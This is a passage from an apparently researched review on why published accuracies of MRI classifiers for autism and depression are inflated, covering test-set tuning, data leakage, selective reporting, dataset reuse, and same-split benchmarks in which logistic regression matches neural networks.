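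Some teams also create duplicates themselves by adding slightly altered copies of each scan to enlarge the training set. If they do so before splitting the data, copies of one scan can end up in both the training and test sets. *Beyond Anatomy* avoided this by making five noisy copies of each of its 280 training subjects and none of the test subjects. Leakage through pre-training is harder to guard against. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) describes a case in which a team first trains a network to tell Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, then adapts it to tell people with mild cognitive impairment from the same healthy people. The network may already have learned to label some of the second task's test subjects as healthy. The same could happen with an autism classifier pre-trained on diagnoses from a pool that included ABIDE.

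### Keeping the best test score

Test-set tuning can raise a score even when nobody has trained on a test subject or used one to select features. Suppose a team tests a classifier with a true accuracy of 67% on 104 people, a tenth of the 1,035 in the preprocessed ABIDE I files. The standard error is √(0.67 × 0.33/104), or 4.6 percentage points. The team tries 20 versions, all with the same true accuracy, and reports the best score. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the reported accuracy averages 67 + 1.87 × 4.6 = 75.6%.

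The gain depends on how many people the team looks at when it makes each choice, and on how many versions it tries.

| Test people behind each choice | Standard error (points) | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 20 | Gain, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 11.3 | 15.2 |
| 87 (one of ten folds of 871) | 5.0 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 12.6 |
| 104 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 11.6 |
| 174 (one of five folds of 871) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
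| 871 (one choice for all folds) | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Averaging over many people in cross-validation protects against this only if the team makes one choice for all the folds. Deep-learning teams often save a version of the network, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the training data (an epoch), and then keep one of them. If a team keeps the checkpoint with the best test score in each fold, each fold's score rises by about 6.7 points in five-fold cross-validation. The average rises by the same amount, because the errors are all upward and don't cancel. Using more folds increases the gain, since each choice then rests on fewer people. In a leave-site-out test, choosing the best of 20 independent versions would add more than 20 points to the score for a site with 15 people.

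The versions a team tries are rarely independent, which reduces the gain. Two checkpoints from the same training run mostly misclassify the same people, so their scores rise and fall together. If any two versions' scores have a correlation of ρ, the gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the best of 20 gains 3.9 points instead of 8.6, and the reported accuracy averages 70.9%. Choosing among random splits is closer to the worst case of independent scores, because each split has mostly different test people. Some versions may also be truly better than others, and then part of the gain would carry over to new patients.

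Roth's experiments show what such choices add in practice.

| What the researcher chooses by test score | Average gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| The best of ten random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) | 0.045 |
| The best of several model configurations | 0.040 |
| The best of several algorithms | 0.013 |
| When to stop training | 0.008 |

Choosing the seed or the configuration raised the AUC in 92% of the datasets. The gain from choosing a seed had disappeared by 5,000 rows, as expected if it came from luck, but ABIDE and REST-meta-MDD both have well under 5,000 people. The gain from choosing a configuration persisted even at 100,000 rows, which Roth attributes to real differences between the models. Choosing when to stop training added little, perhaps because successive versions of one model are so alike. Roth's data were tables, and it is not known whether the effects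 are the same size for images. A large network trained for hundreds of epochs on a few hundred scans may well behave differently.

Researchers can prevent this by making every choice on people outside the test set. El Gazzar, Thomas and Van Wingen (2022), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks for fMRI Analysis*, call tuning on the final test set a "common pitfall". For their comparison on ABIDE and REST-meta-MDD, they searched for the best settings on a separate validation set, then ran five-fold cross-validation. In each fold, they kept the version of the model with the lowest error on 15% of the training subjects. If people in the validation set also appeared in the later test folds, a little information could still have reached the model, but much less than from tuning on the test scores.

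Readers usually cannot tell whether a team tuned its model on the test data. The review *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* does not assess one form of this tuning, designing a network through repeated test runs, because most papers do not describe how they chose their design. A high score does not prove tuning, since other errors or a better method could also produce it.

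### Four results on ABIDE

Rezaei Afshar and Jafari (2025) trained five classifiers on men aged 18 to 30 and tested each once on the same 36 people. Their paper, *Coevolutionary balance of resting-state brain networks in autism*, includes enough detail to show the effect of choosing a classifier by its test score.

| Classifier | Cross-validation accuracy on the training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
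| Naive Bayes | 66.5% | 77.8% |
| Support vector machine | 67.2% | 69.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| XGBoost (a combination of decision trees) | 66.6% | 61.1% |
| Logistic regression | 66.5% | 58.3% |

Rezaei Afshar and Jafari kept the test subjects out of feature selection and tuning, but they chose the best of five classifiers by test score. The abstract reports that classifier's accuracy, 77.8%. The five were practically tied in cross-validation, but their test scores differ by almost 20 points, which isn't surprising with a standard error of about eight points. The support vector machine had the best cross-validation score, and choosing it would have given 69.4%. The average test accuracy of all five is 67.2%.

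They then repeated the analysis without global signal regression, a cleaning step that removes the brain's average signal, and tested on 34 people. Accuracy ranged from 32.4% to 64.7%. The classifier with the best test score also narrowly had the best cross-validation score, so selecting by either score gave the same result.

The 95.0% result in *Beyond Anatomy* comes from one split with 60 test subjects, of whom the classifier presumably labelled 57 correctly. One more mistake would have lowered the score to 93.3%. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 86.3% to 98.3% but note that it doesn't account for model selection. They also say that feedback from the test set "may have guided" the choice of checkpoints.

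Even so, picking the best test score probably doesn't fully explain the result. If the true accuracy were 67%, a classifier would label 57 or more of 60 people correctly about once in six million tries, and no team runs that many. Either the classifier really was much better than 67% on this selected group of 400 people, or something else raised its score. In the same paper's separate analysis of 1,035 people, a support vector machine reached 69.4% and a graph network 58.3%. These scores are ordinary, even though the researchers had included the diagnosis in the ComBat correction, which could have leaked it.

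*Graph Attention Network-Based Detection of Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Kelly, Rimal and Sainju, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 88.8% over 30 runs, each with a new random split, which is better practice than reporting one split. The worst run scored 79.55%. The paper gives the best run's accuracy as both 96.59% and 95.59%. The second figure is probably a misprint, because the paper counts 85 correct out of 88, which is 96.59%, and no whole number out of 88 gives 95.59%. A test set of 88 is about a tenth of the 871 people who pass ABIDE's quality checks, but too small to be a tenth of the 1,035 people the paper describes.

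The best run's accuracy is a poor measure of the method. With 88 test subjects and an accuracy of 88.8%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 3.4 points between runs, and Kelly and colleagues observed 3.7. The best of 30 such runs should therefore reach about 96%.

Picking the best run cannot raise their average, so the average needs a different explanation. The improvement may be real, but the procedure is unclear. They write that the model was "reloaded and evaluated on a new test set each time". If they trained a fresh network after every split, the test subjects were new to it, and their statement that training did not use the test data supports this reading. If they loaded one trained network 30 times, about 80% of the people in a typical new test set would have been in its training data. They planned to release the code once a journal had accepted the paper, and the code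 would show which they did.

Ubaida and colleagues audited a pipeline that had reported a balanced accuracy of 0.999 for autism. They ran its code and reproduced that figure, then corrected the errors step by step.

| Version of the pipeline | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| As released | 0.999 |
| Without the two questionnaire datasets | 0.637 |
| With real model outputs and no selection by test score | 0.557 |
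| With the combining step refitted for each held-out site, and the best remaining system reported | 0.646 |
| With the site correction fitted on training sites only | 0.632 |

The pipeline combined ABIDE scans with two sets of screening questionnaires. In both sets, the label depended only on whether the ten answers summed to at least four for toddlers or seven for adults. A classifier given the answers can get the label by adding them, and this accounted for 36 of the 37 points lost. The pipeline also kept the checkpoint with the best score on the held-out site. When Ubaida and colleagues stopped selecting the checkpoint this way, the network gave nearly everyone the same label. Another part of the pipeline produced its "probabilities" by drawing random numbers around the true diagnosis.

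The table cannot show the effect of test-set tuning alone, because Ubaida and colleagues corrected it in the same step as the false probabilities. The rise to 0.646 reflects a switch to a better system. They measured the effect of the combining step separately. The AUC was 0.697 when they fitted that step on the same people they scored, and 0.682 when they fitted it on the other sites.

This audit covers one pipeline, whose largest error involved questionnaires, so it doesn't show how often papers that use only scans make similar mistakes. Few teams have checked. In a neighbouring field, Miller, Portlock and colleagues (2025), in *Code Error in “Diagnostic Classification and Prognostic Prediction Using Common Genetic Variants”*, examined a classifier that had diagnosed autism from genetic data with 88% accuracy. The original paper didn't link to its code, but they found code in one author's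 online repository, repeated the analysis and concluded that it overestimated predictive ability by about 30%. However, *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a code audit of methods for spotting unusual graphs, cautions that a flaw in released code does not prove that the published results came from that version of the code.

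## Why do published scores on the same dataset differ so much, and what does reuse across papers add?

Most readers see these classifiers in tables that compare a paper's new method with earlier ones on what looks like the same dataset. Luo and colleagues' table for depression lists 13 earlier studies, nine of which used REST-meta-MDD. The table below gives those nine, with Luo and colleagues' own result in the last row, and adds the accuracy you would get by giving everyone the larger group's label.

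| People | Input and classifier | Always guessing the larger group | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 533 | Regional activity measures, specialised classifier | 52.9% | 64.2% |
| 533 | Functional and structural scans, graph and convolutional networks | 52.9% | 65.0% |
| 533 | Functional connectivity, graph network | 52.9% | 73.8% |
| 681 | Functional scans, graph network | 52.3% | 59.7% |
| 1,453 | Functional connectivity, convolutional network | 56.8% | 65.4% |
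| 1,586 | Functional connectivity, graph network | 51.8% | 81.5% |
| 2,121 | Functional connectivity, XGBoost | 51.9% | 72.8% |
| 2,428 | Structural scans, convolutional network | 53.5% | 76.5% |
| 2,428 | Functional connectivity, deep network | 53.5% | 65.4% |
| 2,285 | Four regional measures, combined classifiers | 50.6% | 96.9% |

The scores don't all come from the same people. The samples of 533 contain 282 patients and 251 controls, the same numbers that Southwest University supplied, so those teams presumably used only that site's data. If so, differences between sites can't have affected their scores, which still range from 64.2% to 73.8%. The teams used different measurements, and they may also have tuned their models to different degrees.

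Equal accuracies can also represent different improvements over guessing. The convolutional network and the deep network both scored 65.4%, but the convolutional network was tested on a sample with many more patients than controls. Its score was 8.6 points higher than always guessing the larger group in its sample would give, while the deep network's margin on its own sample was 11.9 points.

The scores also use different metrics. The ENIGMA analysis of structural scans, one of the studies outside REST-meta-MDD, is listed with an "accuracy" of 62%, but *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* describes that figure as a balanced accuracy from before harmonisation. Roth found that switching to another metric changed the ranking of models on 31% of datasets. Copying also introduces errors. The table gives the result of the held-out-site test by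 Qin and colleagues as 81.3% instead of the 83.1% in their own paper, apparently because two digits were swapped.

Luo and colleagues copied the figures because many of the earlier teams had not released their code, so nobody could rerun those methods on the same people with the same splits. They consider the comparison slightly unfair to their own method, because papers usually report their best result and most of the rivals used fewer people. That is a fair description of the rivals' figures, but a new method's figure may also be its best result. Such a table can't show whether one method is better than another, since each row combines a method with its own sample, test and amount of tuning.

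### Which people count as ABIDE?

The same problem is easier to study in autism, because Schielen, Pilmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *The diagnosis of ASD with MRI*, reviewed 134 studies published from 2018 to 2022. Of the 159 experiments in those studies, 88.1% used ABIDE. The supplementary table to *The Diagnosis of ASD with MRI* lists the sample, method and score of each. These six all used the 1,035 people in the preprocessed ABIDE I files:

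| Input and classifier | Cross-validation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Functional connectivity, graph network | 5-fold | 68.0% |
| Excerpts of the time series plus age, sex, handedness and IQ, neural network | 5-fold | 68.1% |
| Selected connections, several neural networks combined | 10-fold | 68.7% |
| Connectivity as a hypergraph, "broad learning" network | 10-fold | 71.8% |
| Selected connections, deep belief network | 10-fold | 76.4% |
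| Wavelet maps of selected region pairs, convolutional network | 10-fold | 95.2% |

The studies used the same people and similar tests, so neither can explain the 27-point range in scores. Sampling error is also a poor explanation, because a score on 1,035 people has a standard error of only about 1.5 points. Five of the six results lie within nine points of each other. The study that reported 95.2% used the diagnoses to choose its region pairs, and the supplementary table does not show whether it did so inside the training folds.

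Other teams use the 871 people who pass stricter quality checks, and their scores in the supplementary table range from 60.9% to 73.7%. Using this group instead of the larger one probably has little effect on the scores. If the 871 are all among the 1,035, a classifier that is 67% accurate on the larger group would be only about 70% accurate on the 871, even if it did no better than chance on the other 164 people.

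Smaller selections leave much more room for choice. In the supplementary table, teams pick single sites, children aged 5 to 10, men only, or four sites with 36 people from each group. Readers often can't reconstruct who was in a sample. Schielen and colleagues describe a study that excluded people for "high motion peaks" and "other scanner artifacts", criteria that nobody else could apply in the same way. Samples of similar size can also contain different people. The usual group of 871 includes 403 autistic people, while another team's group of 869 includes 423.

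In *Confounding Effects on the Performance of Machine Learning Analysis*, Artiles, Al Masry and Saeed (2023) made the choice of subset part of their method. With the stated goal of maximising classification scores, they divided the 17 ABIDE sites into more uniform subsamples and adjusted the connectivity values by regression, ComBat and normalisation. They report an accuracy of 76.4%, 8.8 points above their baseline.

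Uniform groups may be easier to classify, since age and scanner vary less within them. But Abraham and colleagues had found little sign of this when they restricted ABIDE to right-handed males or to the larger sites. Trying several subsamples and reporting the best also favours those that scored well by chance. The abstract by Artiles and colleagues reports a sensitivity of 82.9% and a specificity of 77.0%, both higher than the accuracy. For one classifier tested on one group of people, accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity, so these three figures must combine several tests in some way.

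The supplementary table contains the opposite mismatch, with accuracies higher than both sensitivity and specificity. The 71.8% accuracy on 1,035 people is listed with a sensitivity of 70.8% and a specificity of 65.9%, and another team's 78.1% is listed with 77.2% and 74.1%. Schielen and colleagues reconstructed the counts of correct and incorrect diagnoses from such figures to pool the studies. Their pooled sensitivity of 76.0% has a confidence interval of 74.1 to 77.8%, which is probably too narrow because many of the experiments tested the same people.

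### Small samples and high scores

Smaller studies in the review tended to report better results. A team that combined both ABIDE releases, with 2,085 people, reached 67%, while a classifier for 48 men scanned at San Diego State University reached 100%, and one for 30 women reached 93.3%.

Schielen and colleagues think that differences between sites explain most of this pattern, since large samples usually come from many hospitals and are harder to classify. The trend was not significant among single-site studies, which supports their explanation, but nearly all single-site samples are small, so a trend would be hard to detect. They do not rule out publication bias.

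Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, measured how much of the variation in published scores sample size alone can produce. In an earlier competition, 49 teams had tried to recognise depression from structural scans of 2,240 people. They reached 60 to 65% accuracy on a large separate test set, while many small studies had reported 80% or more. On a balanced set of 934 patients and 934 controls from the competition data, a linear support vector machine classified 61% of people correctly. Flint and colleagues then drew thousands of small samples from the same pool, treating each as a separate study.

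| What they varied | People | Range of accuracies | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole study, testing one person at a time | 20 | 10–95% | 15 points |
| | 100 | 35–81% | 6 points |
| Training set only, tested on 300 others | 20 | 32–69% | 7.1 points |
| | 100 | 51–70% | 3.0 points |
| Test set only, with one fixed classifier | 20 | 35–95% | 10 points |
| | 100 | 51–79% | 4 points |

Classifiers trained on few people never scored above 70% when the test group was large. The very high scores came from small test groups. The same pattern held for 48 other versions of the pipeline and for a dummy classifier that ignored the scans.

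Small test groups produce scores that are too low as often as scores that are too high, so they make small studies look better on average only if high scores are selected. Suppose every classifier has a true accuracy of 61% and only results of at least 70% are published. With 20 test subjects, about 28% of studies would pass, and their average score would be 74%. With 100, about 4% would pass, and their average would be between 71% and 72%. With 1,868, practically none would pass. Published accuracy would then fall as test groups grew, even though every classifier was equally good.

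Flint and colleagues measured the spread of scores but only inferred that high scores were selected for publication, citing publication bias as well established. They also quote negative correlations between sample size and balanced accuracy from earlier work on schizophrenia (−0.34), depression (−0.32) and ADHD (−0.43). Selection would produce such correlations, but so could larger samples being harder to classify. Reviews add further selection. *The diagnostic performance of machine learning*, a meta-analysis on depression, used the best result where a study had tried several models on the same data, and it acknowledges that negative results were missing. Schielen and colleagues also took the most accurate result when a team had not singled one out.

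Luck and selection don't explain every high score from a small sample. If a classifier's true accuracy were 67%, it would label all 48 people correctly about once in 200 million tries. The perfect score at San Diego State therefore needs another cause, such as data leakage or a distinctive group of men.

### What a field learns from one test set

Selection can also inflate scores across papers that use the same cohort. Suppose 100 teams test equally good methods on ABIDE, one after another, and journals accept only a score that beats all earlier ones. The first team is certain to set a record, the second has a probability of one half, the third one third, and so on. The expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. Readers would see about five papers with rising accuracy, although the methods had not improved. If each team tested on a tenth of ABIDE, the last record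 would be almost 12 percentage points too high on average, the same as if one team had kept the best of 100 test scores.

Researchers also learn from one another's papers. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Continual Learning for fMRI-Based Brain Disorder Diagnosis*, again developed a method on ABIDE and REST-meta-MDD, with a common atlas and Pearson correlations cut off at 0.4. If such choices became standard partly because they had scored well on these cohorts, a new model's design reflects information about its own test subjects even though its developers leaked nothing, a problem statisticians call adaptive reuse.

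Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, set out why it is harder to handle than ordinary repeated testing. Take a classifier that was fixed before anyone looked at a test set of *n* people. The probability that its test accuracy differs from its true accuracy by τ or more is at most 2e^(−2nτ²). For *k* classifiers, all fixed in advance, the probability that any of them is that far off is at most *k* times as large. Setting this to 5% gives

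τ = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

With 1,035 people, the margin of error is 4.2 percentage points for one classifier, 6.3 for 100 and 7.9 for 10,000. It grows so slowly that testing thousands of fixed classifiers does little harm.

The calculation fails once researchers design new classifiers after seeing earlier results, because *k* must then include every classifier they would have built if those results had been different. Dwork and colleagues limit this number using the amount of information researchers have received from the test set. If that information fits into *b* bits, there are at most 2^*b* possible histories, so *k* becomes 2^*b*. With 1,035 people, the margin is 7.2 points for 10 bits and 18.8 points for 100 bits, which is roughly the information in a 30-digit number. With 10,000 people, the margin for 100 bits would be only 6.0 points. These margins are worst cases, and ABIDE researchers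 use cross-validation instead of one fixed test set, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they show that a cohort of 1,000 gives much less protection than one of 10,000.

Dwork and colleagues also simulated the problem, using 10,000 random variables unrelated to a random yes-or-no label, with 10,000 cases for training and 10,000 for testing. The simulated analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard error, and added up 500 of them to make a classifier. It appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the test set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

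The size of the error follows from the selection rule. Random values that exceed one standard error average 1.53 standard errors, which is 0.0153 with 10,000 cases. Adding 500 such variables moves each group's average total 500 × 0.0153 = 7.6 away from the dividing line, while individual totals have a standard deviation of √500 = 22.4. This shift of 0.34 standard deviations gives 63% accuracy. With 1,000 test cases, the same procedure would appear to be 86% accurate.

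The analyst in this simulation checked every variable against the test set, whereas a paper on ABIDE gives later researchers little more than a few scores and a description of its method. The analyst therefore learned far more about the test set than researchers do through ordinary reuse. The simulation is more like a team using test subjects to select connections.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is Thresholdout, a program that researchers query instead of using the test set directly. It compares a model's training score with its test score. If they are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test subjects. If they differ, it returns the test score with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. In the simulation, this prevented the false result, and the analyst could still find variables that really were related to the label. But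 the method works only if researchers never see the test subjects' labels. Anyone can already download ABIDE's diagnoses, so the method would need new subjects whose data the organisers keep sealed, as in one autism challenge.

### Does every new analysis need a stricter threshold?

*Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson, Wright and colleagues, 2020) makes a related argument about significance tests. Suppose a researcher tests two relationships in a dataset and gets p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. Correcting for two tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, so only the first result is significant. If two researchers each run one of the tests and publish separately, both results count as significant, though the data and the tests are the same.

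Thompson and colleagues think that neither the passage of time nor a change of researcher justifies dropping the correction for multiple tests. If either did, researchers could avoid every correction by waiting a while between tests or handing them out to colleagues. Their rule of thumb is that tests should be corrected together if one team running them all at once would have to do so.

Thompson and colleagues simulated 100 successive tests on unrelated variables and found at least one false positive almost every time. (The probability is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.) They then tested how 182 behavioural measures relate to the thickness of 68 brain regions in the Human Connectome Project. Correcting for all 12,376 tests at once left two findings. Treating each behavioural measure as a separate paper and correcting only within that paper left 30 or 44, depending on the type of correction. They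 regard the extra findings as mostly false positives, which is plausible but was not confirmed in a new sample.

"Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets" compared three ways to correct for earlier tests. The most lenient, α-debt, divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests so far, so the hundredth test needs a p-value below 0.0005. It gave 2.8 findings on average in the same data. The two stricter methods usually missed even the two findings that survive a full correction. Every option discourages the original team from sharing data, restricts access, or lets false positives accumulate slowly. Nobody knows how many earlier unpublished tests should also be counted.

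Classifier papers rarely depend on a p-value, so these corrections do not carry over directly, but the rule of thumb still applies. A hundred classifiers that separate the same autistic people from the same controls clearly belong together, and if a new one scores two points higher than the rest, that lead has not been tested in a way that accounts for the other 99.

### Evidence from image recognition

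Researchers in image recognition had the same worry, and Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked it in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built new test sets for ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures that developers had used intensively for almost a decade. They drew new pictures from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedure. The accuracy of existing models fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet one.

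Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse had not inflated the old scores, although later authors, including Roth, sometimes cite this drop as proof that it had. They split the drop into the effect of adapting models to the old test set, the effect of the new pictures being different, and random error. With 10,000 new pictures, random error is at most about one point. To separate the other two, they compared many models. If reuse were to blame, newer models should have lost the most, because they had been through more rounds of tuning, but they lost less. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 pictures and 1.1 on the new ImageNet pictures, and the ranking of models hardly changed.

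"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" attributes most of the accuracy drop on its new test sets to harder pictures. Workers judged whether each picture showed the named object, and the share who said yes measures its clarity. On average, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on pictures that matched the estimated clarity of the old test set and by 3.2 points on clearer ones. It rose by 2.1 points on the clearest.

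*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that noise in the clarity estimates had made the new ImageNet pictures harder than intended. Correcting for this left only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a reuse penalty that is the same for every model, because such a penalty would not change the models' ranking. Any such penalty on ImageNet is probably at most a few points.

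*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings in 120 Kaggle competitions, where entrants could check their scores repeatedly on one test set but the final ranking used another. It found little sign of substantial overfitting. In *OpenML*, the developers of the dataset repository of the same name write that they know of no documented case of harm from reuse over time.

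Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks to see what happens when everyone tunes on the test set. Scores rose, but usually by less than they varied between random splits, and the ranking of models barely changed. Comparisons were unfair only when some models had been tuned on the test set and others had not, which may well be the case in a table of scores copied from other papers.

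There are good reasons to doubt that this reassurance extends to brain scans. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) treats chance error as a minor concern because machine-learning test sets usually have at least 10,000 items, but ABIDE I has a tenth of that. Fregonara and colleagues had to try about 15 settings on CIFAR-10 before tuning on the test set clearly helped, compared with at most three on the four smaller tasks. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) also cites theoretical work showing that a test set is harder to overfit when there are many classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 while a diagnosis has two.

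The most important difference may be how far apart the models' scores are. Fregonara and colleagues point out that a ranking holds up only if real differences between models exceed the accidental advantages a particular test set gives them. Image classifiers in the study by Recht and colleagues scored from 21% to 83% on ImageNet, while most autism classifiers score within a few points of each other. If two autism classifiers disagree about 30% of the 1,035 people in ABIDE, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.7 points, so a lead of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

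### The equivalent test for ABIDE

A comparable test would score many published classifiers, unchanged, on new people recruited and scanned in the same way by the same hospitals. Plotting the new scores against the old ones would distinguish between two explanations for a drop. All the models should fall and mostly keep their order if the new people were simply harder to classify, whereas the highest scores should fall furthest if reuse had inflated them. With about 1,000 new people, a drop of four or five points would be detectable even for a single model.

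ABIDE II resembles such a test set, since many of its participants come from institutions that also contributed to ABIDE I. Without the repeat scans, it would have been a clean test for models finished before its release in 2016. Developers of later models could download it, so those models may have been adapted to it too.

The supplementary table to *The Diagnosis of ASD with MRI* includes two results that come close to this test. Deng and colleagues trained and tested the same type of network separately on each release and reached 65.0% on ABIDE I and 65.3% on ABIDE II. Hu and colleagues did the same with another network and reached 68.1% and 67.9%. If the design of these networks had depended on quirks of the people in ABIDE I, accuracy should have fallen on ABIDE II, but it barely changed. However, both teams retrained their models on ABIDE II and could have adjusted the design to suit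 both collections. Their scores were also ordinary. Repeating the test with the 95.2% method would be far more informative, because its accuracy could fall by almost 30 points if the original score was inflated.

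## What do classifiers score when all are tested the same way?

Some teams have rerun many methods on the same people, with the same training and test groups, and chosen each model's settings on a separate validation set. On ABIDE, most of their accuracies are between about 64% and 72%. A linear classifier usually does as well as the best neural network, and graph networks often do worse.

### Graph networks against simpler models

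El Gazzar and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind in 2022, when graph networks were becoming popular in brain imaging. They tested five graph networks against three models that do not use a graph. Two of these, a plain neural network and a support vector machine with a curved boundary, used the connectivity table. The third, a small convolutional network, detected short patterns in the regions' time series. The team used five-fold cross-validation on the nine largest sites from each collection, which gave 1,453 people from REST-meta-MDD and 1,207 from the two ABIDE releases. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy.

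| Model | REST-meta-MDD | ABIDE I and II |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network on time series | 63.2% | 70.6% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 61.9% | 69.5% |
| Plain neural network | 58.4% | 66.6% |
| Graph attention network | 62.9% | 68.2% |
| Graph isomorphism network | 62.7% | 68.5% |
| Graph convolutional network | 62.6% | 67.6% |
| Graph network on time series, learning its own links | 60.7% | 67.8% |
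| Graph network on time series, fixed links | 58.2% | 65.3% |

The convolutional network scored highest on both collections, but it beat the best graph network by only 0.3 points for depression and 2.1 for autism, and most models' scores varied by two or three points between folds. None of the three simpler models was linear, so the comparison did not show how well a linear classifier would do.

El Gazzar and colleagues also trained the models to predict sex from UK Biobank scans. They varied the training set from 500 to 5,000 people and always tested on the same 500 others. The convolutional network did best at the smaller sizes, but the graph network that learned its own links caught up at 5,000. This suggests that some complex models need scans from more people than ABIDE or REST-meta-MDD includes.

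Han, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Functional Brain Connectome Analysis*, added the missing linear classifiers. They split each of four datasets, including 1,009 people from ABIDE, into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and averaged the results of ten random runs. The best existing model reached an AUC of 0.737 on ABIDE. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted connections and converts the total into a probability, scored higher than most of the graph networks and did not differ significantly from the best ones.

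To find out why, Han and colleagues varied the share of links between regions along which the graph networks pass information. Standard graph networks did best with few or no links, and their scores fell as the team added more. Each region usually starts with its own row of the correlation table, which already describes its relation to every other region. Scores fell because passing information along the links mixes these rows, which makes the regions more alike and weakens the differences that might reveal a diagnosis. Two of the networks avoided this drop because they also carry the original connectivity values past the mixing step. When the team removed that bypass, those two networks' scores fell too.

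Han and colleagues then built a hybrid in which a linear model uses the connectivity table and a graph network uses the time series. Its AUC on ABIDE was 0.732, no better than the best existing model.

### A network that lost its lead

One model in that comparison had scored much higher when it was introduced. *Brain Network Transformer* (Kan, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reported an AUC of 0.802 and 71.0% accuracy on ABIDE for a network that learns how much weight to give every other brain region when it represents each one. The paper compared it with nine other neural networks but no linear classifier. Han and colleagues tested the same design on what looks like the same sample, 1,009 people of whom 516 were autistic. No existing model scored above 0.737 in their test, so the transformer's AUC must have been at least 0.065 lower than first reported.

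The choice of test group may explain part of the loss. An AUC measured on about 200 people, a fifth of this sample, has a standard error of about 0.03. Kan and colleagues' five runs had a standard deviation of only 0.010, which would be surprisingly small if each run had tested different people. The runs probably shared one test group, which may have been easy to classify. Han and colleagues' ten runs had a standard deviation of 0.044, about what different test groups would produce.

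### Linear classifiers on ABIDE in 2026

Two papers from 2026 test both logistic regression and several neural networks. *SPD-MetaFormer Is What You Need for Small-Data Brain Decoding* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models on the 1,035 people in the preprocessed ABIDE I files, using the same ten random splits for every model. Each split has 828 people for training, 103 for validation and 104 for testing, with sites and diagnoses spread evenly. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* compares models on 787 people from 22 sites, using three folds, three random seeds and a coarser atlas of 116 regions. Both teams chose settings on validation data. The table gives AUC.

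| Model | 1,035 people, 200 regions | 787 people, 116 regions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.785 | 0.724 |
| Plain neural network | 0.787 | 0.710 |
| BrainNetCNN (convolutional network for connectivity tables) | 0.767 | 0.686 |
| Graph convolutional network | 0.727 | 0.632 |
| Graph attention network | – | 0.663 |
| Brain Network Transformer | – | 0.676 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | – | 0.670 |
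| MAtt (attention between connectivity tables) | 0.772 | – |
| SPDNet-BN (network for correlation tables) | 0.789 | – |
| SPD-MetaFormer | 0.791 | – |

Logistic regression came first in one study and was 0.006 behind the winner in the other. SPD-MetaFormer's accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 71.3% for logistic regression, a difference of six correct labels in 1,040 test predictions. SPD-MetaFormer is also the smaller model, with 10,538 adjustable parameters, while logistic regression on 200 regions has 19,900 weights, one for each connection.

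The four models in both columns score 6 to 10 points lower in the second study but rank in almost the same order. The second study used a different sample, fewer people for training (about 525 instead of 828) and fewer brain regions. These differences changed the scores much more than replacing logistic regression with the best network did.

*It's the Geometry, Not the Model* offers a reason why extra complexity gains so little. People's connectivity tables differ along far fewer directions than they have connections. The researchers measured this with the effective rank. If *p*ᵢ is the share of all variation that lies along the *i*-th principal component, then

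effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

ABIDE's 6,670 connections had an effective rank of 108.5, meaning that their variation was equivalent to variation spread evenly over about 109 directions. Logistic regression on roughly the first 109 components recovered all of the above-chance AUC it had reached with every connection, while the next 109 or so gave an AUC of only 0.545. If the usable signal lies in about a hundred directions and a weighted sum can already capture it, a deeper network has little room to improve on logistic regression.

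That argument applies to connectivity tables. When trained on the raw time series, a simple linear method did poorly and a convolutional network recovered the signal. El Gazzar and colleagues' best model also used time series, so complex models may help more with that kind of data.

### Has the ceiling moved since 2017?

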